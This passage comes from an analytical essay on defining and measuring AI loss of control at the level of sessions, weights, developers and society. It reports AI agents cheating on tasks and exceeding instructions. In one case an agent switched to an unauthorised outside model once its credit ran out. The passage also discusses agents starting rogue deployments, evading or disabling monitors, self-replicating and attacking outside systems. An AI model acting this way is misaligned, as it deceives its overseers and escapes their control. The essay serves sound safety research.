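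Guan and colleagues also cast doubt on the idea that weights alone determine what a model can do. Earlier researchers had considered models of this size too weak to pose a serious threat of self-replication. Guan and colleagues attribute their different result largely to the software around the model, which supplied information the weights lacked.

### Scoring the model instead of its sessions

If dangerous tendencies are in the weights, it should be possible to test a model once and predict how its instances will behave. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* tries this with 13 models. The researchers gave each one 29 sets of tests and averaged the results into three factors, each between 0 and 1: misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and evasion of monitoring (E). They then multiplied the three:

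score = M × C × E.

They multiply the three factors because they think loss of control requires all of them, so a low value for one should pull the whole score down. Multiplying fractions produces small scores, and a model with 0.5 on every factor would score 0.125. The actual scores of 0.06 to 0.17, which aren't probabilities, correspond to a typical factor value of about 0.39 for the lowest-scoring model and 0.55 for the highest.

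To test whether the scores predicted behavior, the researchers ran the models through 400 contained simulations. A model failed if it carried out a specified harmful action and the monitor, an older OpenAI model called GPT-4.1, did not catch it. Across the 13 models, the correlation between score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is a strong correlation, but the sample is small, and five of the 13 models are versions of Qwen. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95.

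Predicting what a model would do in a particular scenario was harder. The researchers adjusted the scores to the motives, capabilities and forms of evasion in each scenario, but the correlation was still only 0.57, which means the scores account for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Some of the rest is chance, because each failure rate comes from only 20 cases. The correlation may overstate how well the method works, since the researchers designed the scenarios around the same categories they used for scoring, and real incidents will not fit those categories so neatly.

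The framework's other experiments help separate the effects of the weights from those of their surroundings. The researchers retrained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to correct its worst motives, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. This supports the weights-level view, since a change to the file changed the behaviour of every instance tested. But they also reduced failures without changing the weights. When they gave the monitor information about which kinds of evasion this model was best at, the failure rate fell from 32% to 30% overall, and from 48% to 37% in scenarios where agents competed with one another. Together, the two changes lowered the overall rate to 22%. Three Qwen models also had misaligned-motive scores 18% to 33% higher when they reasoned at length before answering.

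So a score for "the model" describes the model in a particular mode and, for the failure rates, under a particular monitor. Uuk and colleagues make a similar point about studying a model's internal workings. They compare it to knowing how a virus works, which is not enough to predict how it will spread through a population.

This matters most for an escaped copy, because it may run where there is no monitor. A model that developers consider safe because monitors usually catch it would then lose that protection, and its evasion score would no longer apply. Under the framework's formula, the total for a model that scores 0.5 on every factor would rise from 0.125 to 0.25 if it were certain to evade the monitor. By contrast, agents could set up a rogue deployment on the developer's own servers without any copy of the weights leaving the company.

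## The case for assessing a developer's whole deployment

The likelihood of a rogue deployment depends not only on the model but also on which tools and accounts the staff give to agents, which sessions the monitors cover, who reads the alerts and who has the authority to switch the agents off. Two companies could therefore run identical weights and face very different risks, which testing the model alone cannot show.

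Companies differ in these respects. Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve any access to the weights, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity that covers AI risk. In May 2026, Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

A developer also controls all these safeguards, so an assessor can examine them together and a regulator can hold one organisation responsible for them. California's SB 53 already partly takes this approach. As Carlucci and colleagues note, it requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

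An evaluation at release also comes too late, because companies use new models internally before they release them. They may never release some of the most capable models, which would then never get this evaluation.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR announced in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it would assess each company "as an entity" instead of focusing on a single model, then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The first result, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

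Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the two agreed on which confidential details METR could publish. The companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole.

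METR organised its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, as in a criminal investigation. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards. Tests of a model can provide evidence about means and motive, but opportunity depends largely on the company.

To assess means, METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. David Rein, a METR researcher, compiled 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for defeating Anthropic's monitoring, and Anthropic's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart.

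Most of the evidence on motive came from cheating. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. On one programming task, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts once the task was hard enough. In another test, its assigned account ran out of credit, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. 80,000 Hours argues that agents might also start rogue deployments to get extra computing power that would help them finish their tasks. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that takes extra computing power to finish a job may have little reason to keep it afterwards.

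To study opportunity, Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that Rein disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But Rein could plan in private, and the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes. The companies' best models could not reason at length without writing it down, which made it hard for them to plan in secret. METR therefore judged that current models would find it very hard to do what Rein did.

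### Minimal and robust rogue deployments

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a minimal rogue deployment. In such a deployment, according to 80,000 Hours, an agent would take about as much computing power as its human user could access, set up machines to run agents on it, and hide them from casual oversight. The weakness Rein found in Anthropic's cloud jobs would have let roughly one copy of an existing frontier model run unnoticed.

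A rogue deployment is robust to the extent that it can withstand the developer's security and monitoring. METR found that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation or keep one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A minimal rogue deployment is therefore a loss of control over some instances, which the developer can still stop once it notices them. Only a highly robust rogue deployment would amount to losing control of the developer's whole deployment.

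Large rogue deployments are much harder than small ones partly because the risk of detection accumulates with each action. If monitors independently notice each suspicious action with probability *d*, an agent that takes *n* such actions remains unnoticed with probability (1 − d)^n. With *d* at 2%, an agent that needs ten actions would escape notice 82% of the time, and one that needs 200 would escape notice less than 2% of the time. Rein similarly estimated that Anthropic's monitoring might well miss a particular rogue action but would probably catch a misaligned model within days, or weeks at most.

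The calculation no longer holds if an early action disables the monitor, because later actions then carry little risk of detection. Rein found such a weakness, which could have let a model evade Anthropic's offline monitoring completely. Models were very poor at exploiting it, even with Rein's help. The companies were therefore protected in early 2026 partly by the agents' incompetence, which better training could remove even if the companies' safeguards stayed the same.

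METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second round had appeared by late November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The spring finding is therefore a poor guide to what agents could do by the end of the year.

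METR published narrower reviews of Anthropic in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. That review was about the automation of AI research at one company, so it did not update the finding about rogue deployments.

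### Safety as a hierarchy of controllers

A company can lose control of an agent even if the agent doesn't try to escape. The account of control that Barrett and colleagues take from STAMP also describes whole organisations as hierarchies of controllers. Each level sends control actions (such as instructions, permissions and stop commands) to the level below and receives feedback about the results.

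The essay *Engineering a Safer World*, which shares its title with a book by the MIT professor Nancy Leveson, applies this view to AI. The monitoring system and the user oversee the agent, company leaders oversee the monitoring, and regulators, courts and the public oversee the company. A controller at any level has to observe what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. A developer observes its agents mainly through logs, so it could lose control if the logs were false, even if every stop button still worked. A regulator might have good information but lack the staff to analyse it.

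Barrett and colleagues worked out the causes of control loss only for a simple control system. They have not yet fully addressed systems with several AI agents, systems with no single controller or a mix of human and AI controllers, or systems in which an AI changes its own training. AI companies already run systems with several of these features. Their agents work in parallel, and other models monitor the agents and review their code.

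Carlucci and colleagues come closer to this setting. They reconstruct the safeguards of their generic AI company from developers' public documents and from law. They list the loss of "human agency or control over internal infrastructure or codebase" among the losses in their analysis. This makes it a harm in itself, even if nothing has broken yet, whereas many researchers treat loss of control as a dangerous state that may lead to harm. They think it could develop gradually, without any single dramatic failure.

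### About fifty gaps in the published rules

Carlucci and colleagues first checked whether the published rules form a complete system. For each of 21 control relationships, they asked which person or program acts, on what, and how the result gets back to them. They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents are fairly detailed about access controls, monitoring and code review, but give much less detail about who sets the policies behind them.

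| Decision | Who makes it, according to public documents? |
|---|---|
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | An executive-level safety officer |
| Pause, restrict or replace a model in use when confidence in it falls | Nobody named |
| Maintain the policy on the model's access to sensitive resources | Nobody named |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and write the summaries that SB 53 requires | Nobody named |
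| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Nobody named |

The first two rows matter most for control. The documents name someone who can expand a deployment early, but nobody who can contract it. Carlucci and colleagues narrow this gap somewhat by also giving the safety officer authority over scaling decisions, which can include restricting the scope of deployment. But restricting scope in a scaling decision is different from pulling back a model that is already in use, perhaps at night and against the wishes of the teams that rely on it.

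These are gaps in public documents, and a company may have assigned every one of these duties internally. The analysts acknowledge that the number 50 also depends on how they divided up the system. The count shows how little an outsider can verify, but it does not measure how unsafe any company is.

Their second analysis looked for control actions that would be unsafe in a particular context. A correct stop command becomes unsafe if it arrives too late, for example because approval takes time or an alert sits in a queue. OpenAI has reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of around 30 minutes before review. The monitoring led to roughly 1,000 moderate-severity escalations over five months. The coverage figure doesn't measure the review delay. The engineer's runaway job deleted files for 40 minutes, so a reviewer who first saw it after 30 minutes could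 have prevented only the last quarter of the damage.

The third analysis covered ways that ordinary work could weaken well-designed controls. A safety team may grant one more exception to a permission rule, remove an alert that has never caught anything, or leave review requirements unchanged while agents write more code. Each decision can be reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error. Because the same policies govern the agent, its users, the reviewers and the monitors, this drift could weaken several safeguards at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault makes many supposedly separate units fail together.

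A new model can suddenly create a similar problem, since the monitors may still be tuned to the old one. Agents also learn what normal code looks like from a codebase that earlier agents helped write. If the earlier agents had a systematic bias, it could get into the tests meant to detect it.

Counting misbehaving sessions could miss all of this because each session might look normal, and testing the model before release could miss it because the problems develop later. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data and did not confirm that such drift is happening at any company. They leave ranking the hazards by likelihood to people with access to a developer's records. Their third method also assumes that nobody is deliberately evading the controls, so it does not cover the misaligned agents that METR had in mind.

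### Why a company's losses are not society's

Carlucci and colleagues start from losses that the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable, identify the dangerous states that could lead to them, and turn each state into a requirement. Their six losses are all losses to the developer, including loss of reputation, revenue and control of its code. They leave out deaths among the public and the loss of human control over the planet because these are losses to society.

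Adding society-wide requirements to a developer's list would make the list much harder to use. Engineers can design for a requirement such as "The company must be able to stop an agent before it can do serious damage", and an auditor can test it. But meeting the requirement "No AI system may operate beyond human control anywhere" depends on rival companies, cloud providers and governments. A developer given that requirement could not meet it alone, and nobody else would be responsible for it.

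Merging the two levels would also hide conflicts of interest. Reporting an embarrassing incident may damage a developer's reputation but give society information it needs. Anthropic faced criticism after disclosing its models' actions on outside websites, but other developers could learn from the disclosure. An analyst who simply added the developer's losses to society's might recommend against disclosing such an incident.

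A developer can also recover without society recovering, and vice versa. It can restore its own systems after its weights are stolen while society still has to deal with the stolen copy. Or it could lose control of its codebase and go bankrupt without lasting harm to the public.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that their framing appears to understate the stakes. They count harm to outsiders mainly through its effects on the company, such as a fine or lost customers. A company might therefore meet every requirement derived from its own losses and still impose a risk the public would reject.

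### Help from outside

One objection is that assessing a developer's whole deployment exaggerates the danger, because it leaves out what outsiders could do after the developer loses control. A cloud provider could disconnect the deployment, and governments might take emergency measures, so the loss need not be final. Hugging Face, for example, detected and contained the attack on its systems by OpenAI's models.

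Those outsiders are usually slower and know less. Leveson notes that safety standards can take years to develop or change, so they may lag behind current technology. Outsiders also rely on the company for much of their feedback. If its staff can no longer tell which agents changed the monitoring code, the only thing they can tell a regulator to switch off is everything.

The levels above the company may weaken at the same time. *Engineering a Safer World* describes loss of control as an initial breach that escalates because AI systems can affect the institutions meant to oversee them. For example, automating research leaves fewer employees who might notice a problem or blow the whistle. An agent that copies itself to outside machines escapes the developer's logs and many of society's means of stopping it. Assessors should therefore not treat the chance of outside rescue as independent of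 what went wrong at the company.

The objection is still correct about severity, since losing control of a deployment is less serious than losing every means of stopping it. But the developer is the controller closest to the agents, and an assessment that counted only cases where outsiders had also lost control would give no warning while the problem was still confined to one company.

### Companies that nobody has assessed

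METR's pilot covered four companies that had agreed to take part. Each could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also let participants redact or anonymise non-public details, and it noted the redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

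Later reviews also depended on developers' cooperation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of that report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

Leaving companies out could greatly change an estimate of the risk for the whole industry. Suppose there are ten developers, and the four that volunteer for assessment each have a 1% chance per year of losing control of their deployment. If the other six each have a 5% chance and all ten are independent, the chance that at least one loses control is 29%. An estimate based only on the four assessed companies would be 4%. No one knows the real figures, but companies that open themselves to inspection may well be more careful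 than those that refuse.

METR may eventually cover more of the industry, and it now lists Amazon among the companies piloting its risk assessments. But an assessment of a developer's own deployment would still not cover copies of its published weights.

Ajeya Cotra, who led METR's assessment with Hjalmar Wijk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that no developer's public safety claims adequately cover all the important questions about loss of control, and that the existing claims are too imprecise to verify. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge their conclusions and competing companies can copy methods that work. A voluntary assessment can show that one company's controls are weak, but it can't require competitors to adopt controls. Cotra thinks reducing the risk to an acceptable level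 will probably also require shared technical standards, enforced uniformly across the industry and internationally.

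## The case for measuring society's ability to stop a system

When someone loses control at one of the narrower levels, somebody else can usually step in. An administrator can kill an engineer's runaway job, police may be able to seize a thief's server, and a cloud provider can disconnect a developer that no longer controls its own agents. When society loses control, nobody is left to step in. This is the strongest reason for measuring the risk at that level, since it is the only one where the loss comes close to what most people fear from "loss of control".

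The society level also includes safeguards that no developer owns. Suppose two countries host identical AI companies. In one country, hospitals and water suppliers can work for a month without the internet, and in the other they fail within two days. An assessment of the companies would give the same result for both, but only the first government could shut down the internet for weeks to stop a runaway system without losing hospitals and water.

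### What "anyone" rules out

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Because the definition says "anyone", it excludes cases where a single company or government can stop the system at a reasonable cost. The July attack on Hugging Face would not count, because Hugging Face contained it and OpenAI could end the test. Stix and colleagues' category of strict loss of control is similarly demanding.

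In the January 2025 edition, the second condition was instead that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. The two wordings can lead to different conclusions about the same case. If governments could stop a system only by switching off a continent's electricity for a month, they would have a clear but extremely costly path to regaining control. That is a loss of control under the newer wording and arguably not under the older one. Conversely, if nobody can find a system, there is no clear path to stopping it, even if removing it would cost little once it was found.

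The newer wording is easier to apply in advance, since engineers can estimate what a shutdown would cost. But it sets no figure for "extremely costly", so under the same definition one analyst could set the threshold at a billion dollars and another at a million deaths.

The definitions also differ in practice over passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its section on loss of control to active cases, in which AI systems undermine human control, and partly covers passive cases in a section on human autonomy. The Singapore document includes both.

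In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for such an event. For example, they could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication or work alone for long enough. The later worm and the attack on Hugging Face weaken part of that conclusion. But the worm ran on an isolated network, and the attack ended once people noticed it, so neither shows that a system could survive a determined effort to stop it by everyone able to help.

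### What stopping a system would take

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the newer definition and covers what a response would involve. An AI system operating on a global scale would depend on five kinds of infrastructure: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, factories and other production, and electric power. To contain the system, authorities would have to deny it enough of these. The list is ordered roughly by how much collateral damage this would cause, from least to most, since people depend on electricity far more than on any particular data centre.

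If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, so the only remedy is to prepare beforehand so that control can always be regained. Gruetzemacher suggests physical controls that only humans can operate to shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that will not run an autonomous machine without cryptographic authorisation. These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get around.

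If regaining control is possible but extremely difficult, the right response depends on how people lost it. In an adversarial loss, an AI system intentionally undermines human control and adapts to whatever people do. Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, with approval from higher authorities at each step. Each measure stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. An accidental loss comes from the way systems interact or from people's dependence on them. For example, many agents might compete for energy or money too fast for anyone to supervise. Breaking the connections between them should end the problem, so Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers that act automatically and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges already halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems.

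Gruetzemacher then sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Scale of disruption | Response to an adversarial loss | Response to an accidental loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One data centre at most | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, compulsory human checks |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on computing, networks or robots | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks |
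| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Cutting power and production despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Suppose the coding agent has started acting against its developer. While it runs in only one data centre, the developer can disconnect that building, which is a Class 0 response. If its copies have spread to rented servers in a dozen countries, the authorities need Class 1 measures, which work only on infrastructure they can identify and reach. If the copies have moved to millions of privately owned devices, a Class 2 shutdown may be the only option left, and it could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

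Class 0 fits the definition badly because it includes events that a developer can easily stop without help, and such a system is hardly outside anyone's control. The classes are more useful for deciding where loss of control begins. An analyst could say that society has lost control when stopping the system would take at least a Class 2 response. This is more precise than "extremely costly" and still covers cases where recovery is possible.

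A system can survive containment. Gruetzemacher warns that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies that start again when the authorities restore services. The authorities would have to find and remove those copies first, or leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. The disruption involved in regaining control therefore depends on how long the search takes, which nobody can know at the start. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, although a Class 2 response would require extremely high confidence that the threat was real.

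### The price of acting worldwide

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat.

The most destructive option would be to detonate nuclear weapons in space, creating electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics on the ground. Each detonation would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded, while the pulses could badly damage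 the power grid that people rely on. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the operation for a first strike and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably incomplete. Networks meet at more than a thousand exchange points, and there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private connections. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but the rest could still get through by other routes. The United States has more influence over the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, because nine of the twelve organisations that run its central servers are based there. But that system is mainly a convenience for people, and a capable AI might manage without it. Meanwhile, people would have to organise the AI's removal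 without the internet.

The third measure would be to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These programs could use whole data centres, while the rogue system might have to find machines wherever it could. Vermeer thinks this measure is more likely to work than the others, but it is still speculative. The restrictions needed to keep such a program under human control might prevent it from defeating the rogue system, but without them it might become another system that nobody could stop.

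Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should prevent the situation from arising. But the study excludes local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and anything that would take lengthy negotiation with other countries. It therefore gives good reason to doubt that the United States could stop such a system alone and at short notice. It provides much less evidence about what several governments could do with a plan already in place, and Vermeer expects that advance coordination would create better options.

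Governments do not yet seem to have such a plan. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also written for RAND, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warns that containment may fail if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. Governments that hesitate could therefore lose the chance to stop a system. The paper defines loss of control more broadly, as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, so its plans would also cover emergencies that a developer could still end by itself.

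### Loss without an escape

People can also lose the ability to stop a system that stays on known servers and obeys every command. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how this could happen through dependence. If hospitals, banks or transport companies rely on an AI system and have no workable alternative, they may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch it off but be unable to accept the consequences. Their control depends on whether they can, in practice, work without it. Independent backup systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsals of the changeover make stopping less disruptive.

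Suppose thousands of companies use the coding agent to maintain payment and hospital software, and investigators find that it has been inserting faults. The developer could stop every instance within a minute. But regaining control this way would still be extremely damaging if too few programmers understood the code, because a shutdown might do more harm in a week than the faults do in a year.

Some evidence suggests that people lose skills they hand over to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) uses a mathematical model to explore where such losses could lead. In the model, a society that delegates a skill for a decade needs centuries of practice without AI to recover it, though this figure should not be taken as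 a forecast. The more practical result is that perfectly reliable AI leaves people most vulnerable in the long run, because they never have to do the work themselves. The proposed remedy is regular practice without AI, much as the US aviation regulator recommends that pilots do more manual flying.

Dependence on AI can also weaken people's influence over the institutions that would decide whether to stop a system. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and governments serve human interests both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because they need people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would need fewer employees and governments would rely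 less on taxing their citizens' earnings. Governments that depend on oil revenue already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect revenue from AI to have a similar effect.

In this scenario, companies and governments hand over decisions to AI because competitors that do so perform better. No AI system has to escape, disobey or seize power. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Using one institution to fix another may backfire. For instance, a state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the overall loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

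The process might begin before AI agents replace anyone outright. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that people working alone will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, it could still spread through the economy.

The main objection is that people would fight back. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that worsens the problem but omit the feedback that would slow it. They show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas past technologies have met with political movements and conflict. Fear of losing control could itself change people's behaviour, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can start a run on it. Kulveit and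 colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. The disagreement is largely about whether people would organise while strikes, votes and taxes still gave them power. Even if they did, Jedlička expects that the conflict could be highly disruptive.

Gruetzemacher includes gradual disempowerment among accidental losses and calls one version "slow capture", a loss of control over many years through growing dependence. Circuit breakers are poorly suited to that kind of loss because they work by interrupting something that is moving too fast, while slow capture is gradual and leaves people too dependent to tolerate an interruption.

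### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

Dependence and disempowerment are easier to describe with a broader definition of control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals whose outcome is not already certain, and to reach them reliably. By this definition, a farmer who has a large harvest but cannot cook lacks control over something important, because the farmer will still go hungry.

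Control in this sense has four requirements. A person or group must be able to choose goals and change them. They need a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which Chin and colleagues call requisite variety. Finally, the goals of a group's parts must fit together well enough for the whole to succeed. Individuals, organisations and humanity can each fall short on any of these to varying degrees, so they can lose control gradually.

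People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. If automated trading disrupted food deliveries, a city might be unable to feed itself even though no system had taken charge of the food supply. A society could also lack direct control over some AI systems and still reliably get what it wants. Chin and colleagues therefore think that AI far short of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human abilities) can cause losses of control, and that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

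This account describes slow losses better than a definition based on the ability to stop a system, but it is much harder to turn into a frequency. A drought or a recession also keeps people from reaching their goals, so an analyst would have to work out how much of the loss was due to AI. The result would measure how much control people have in different areas of life, with no obvious point at which to record that society has lost control.

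### A boundary that is hard to see

No society-wide loss of control has occurred, so any estimate of its frequency must rely on forecasts or on models of how it might happen. It would also be hard to tell when one had begun. The surest way to find out whether governments can stop a system is for them to try, but no government will cut off a continent's electricity as an experiment. Vermeer makes the same point about electromagnetic pulses, whose real effects are probably impossible to know without setting one off.

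Gradual losses of control are even harder to observe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice their control declining until they have already given up their authority. Researchers have not yet found the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically weakened. A measure would be of little use as a warning if it detected a loss only after people had lost the power to respond.

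Defenders of this level can answer that society's ability to stop a system can be measured before that ability fails. A government could time how long it takes to disconnect a data centre, or test how many days a hospital can work without its AI tools. Such tests don't measure how likely a runaway system is, and a system that resisted would be harder to stop than one in a drill. But repeating them each year would show whether stopping a system was becoming slower or more disruptive.

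### Whose ability counts as society's

"Society" could mean one state, all states together or any coalition able to stop a system. Emergency planners often use the first meaning. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played senior US officials advising on the American response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Countries also differ in the kind of institution they assign the problem to. Uuk and colleagues note that South Korea's AI Safety Institute has loss of control within its mandate, while its American counterpart focuses mainly on other risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons.

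A single state may be unable to stop a system that runs in many countries. Gruetzemacher notes that governments would then have to coordinate or violate one another's sovereignty. Now suppose a dangerous system runs entirely in one country, whose government could switch it off but refuses to. Neighbouring countries have no control over the system, but under the wording of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no loss of control has occurred, because somebody could stop it.

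The choice of meaning can also change the numbers greatly. Suppose five governments host parts of a system, and each has a 90% chance of acting in time, independently of the others. If all five have to act, the chance of stopping the system is 59%. If any three are enough, it is 99%. In reality the decisions would not be independent, because the governments would watch one another and might all rely on the same faulty intelligence.

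The third meaning, any capable coalition, is closest to the word "anyone". But an analyst can test a claim about it only after specifying who is in the coalition, what each member would have to switch off, and how quickly.

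## How the level changes the estimated frequency

A frequency of AI loss of control is meaningful only if it specifies the event being counted and the exposure, such as a developer-year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coding agent now runs 10 million sessions a day, and that one session in a million keeps running after a stop command. The developer loses control of 10 instances a day, or 3,650 per developer-year. If each loss stays confined to its instance, the count at the other three levels is zero.

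The unit of exposure can change the estimated frequency even when everyone counts the same event. Suppose agents work a million hours a day in sessions that average six minutes, and there is one loss of control per 100,000 agent-hours, or 10 a day. If customers start giving the agents longer jobs, so that sessions average an hour, but the number of sessions and the hourly rate stay the same, there will be 100 losses a day. The rate per agent-hour is unchanged, but the rate per session is ten times higher. A rate per model-year also depends on how many versions of the model the developer runs. If the developer divides the original traffic evenly among ten versions, the rate falls from 3,650 per model-year to 365, even though the agents behave the same.

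A limit on the rate of loss of control allows the total to grow with use. A developer allowed at most one loss per million sessions can have 10 a day at 10 million sessions a day, and 100 a day at 100 million.

### From one developer to the whole world

A rate per developer-year is useful to a company deciding on its own safeguards. A government is more likely to ask whether any developer will lose control. If each of *k* developers loses control of its deployment at an average rate of *r* times a year, the chance of at least one such loss in a year is

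1 − exp(−kr),

where exp(−kr) is the chance that the year passes without any. With five developers and an invented rate of 0.01, or once a century for each company, the result is about 5%. Over ten years the exponent is ten times larger and the chance is about 39%.

The formula assumes that the rates stay constant and that developers' losses are independent. If the rates differ between developers, an analyst can use their sum in place of *kr*. Dependence is harder to account for. Five companies may rent servers from the same cloud provider, use the same open-source software or hire the same outside testers. In the extreme case, where every loss comes from a fault that hits all five at once, the chance of any loss in a year is only 1%, but that loss involves the whole industry. Analysts who wrongly assume independence will overestimate how often at least one developer loses control and underestimate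 how often several do so together.

The conversion changes the exposure but not the event. The 39% is the chance that at least one developer loses control of its own deployment within ten years. It would be a mistake to report it as the chance that society loses control, because cloud companies and governments might stop the agents every time. Estimating the chance for society also requires the probability that outsiders fail to stop the agents after a developer has lost control.

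### Copies that fail together

Common-cause failure matters most where many units are nearly identical, as copies of a model are. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and the chance that all fail is 0.001^1000, or 10^−3000.

If each of 1,000 copies has a 0.001 chance of failing, and 1% of each copy's failures come from a cause that makes every copy fail at once, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000. The chance that at least one fails is still about 63%, as it would be if the copies failed independently. Someone who counted only individual failures would therefore see almost no sign of the shared cause, even though it accounts for nearly all of the risk that every copy fails.

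For copies of one model, a shared fraction of 1% could easily be too low, because they share their weights and often their instructions, monitor and software updates. Instances can also coordinate, as the agents on the German wiki did. A weights-level loss therefore needs separate estimates for one copy being out of control and for all of them being out of control. In the example, the shared fraction hardly affects the probability for one copy but almost entirely determines the probability for all copies, which could be as high as 1 in 1,000 if every failure had a shared cause.

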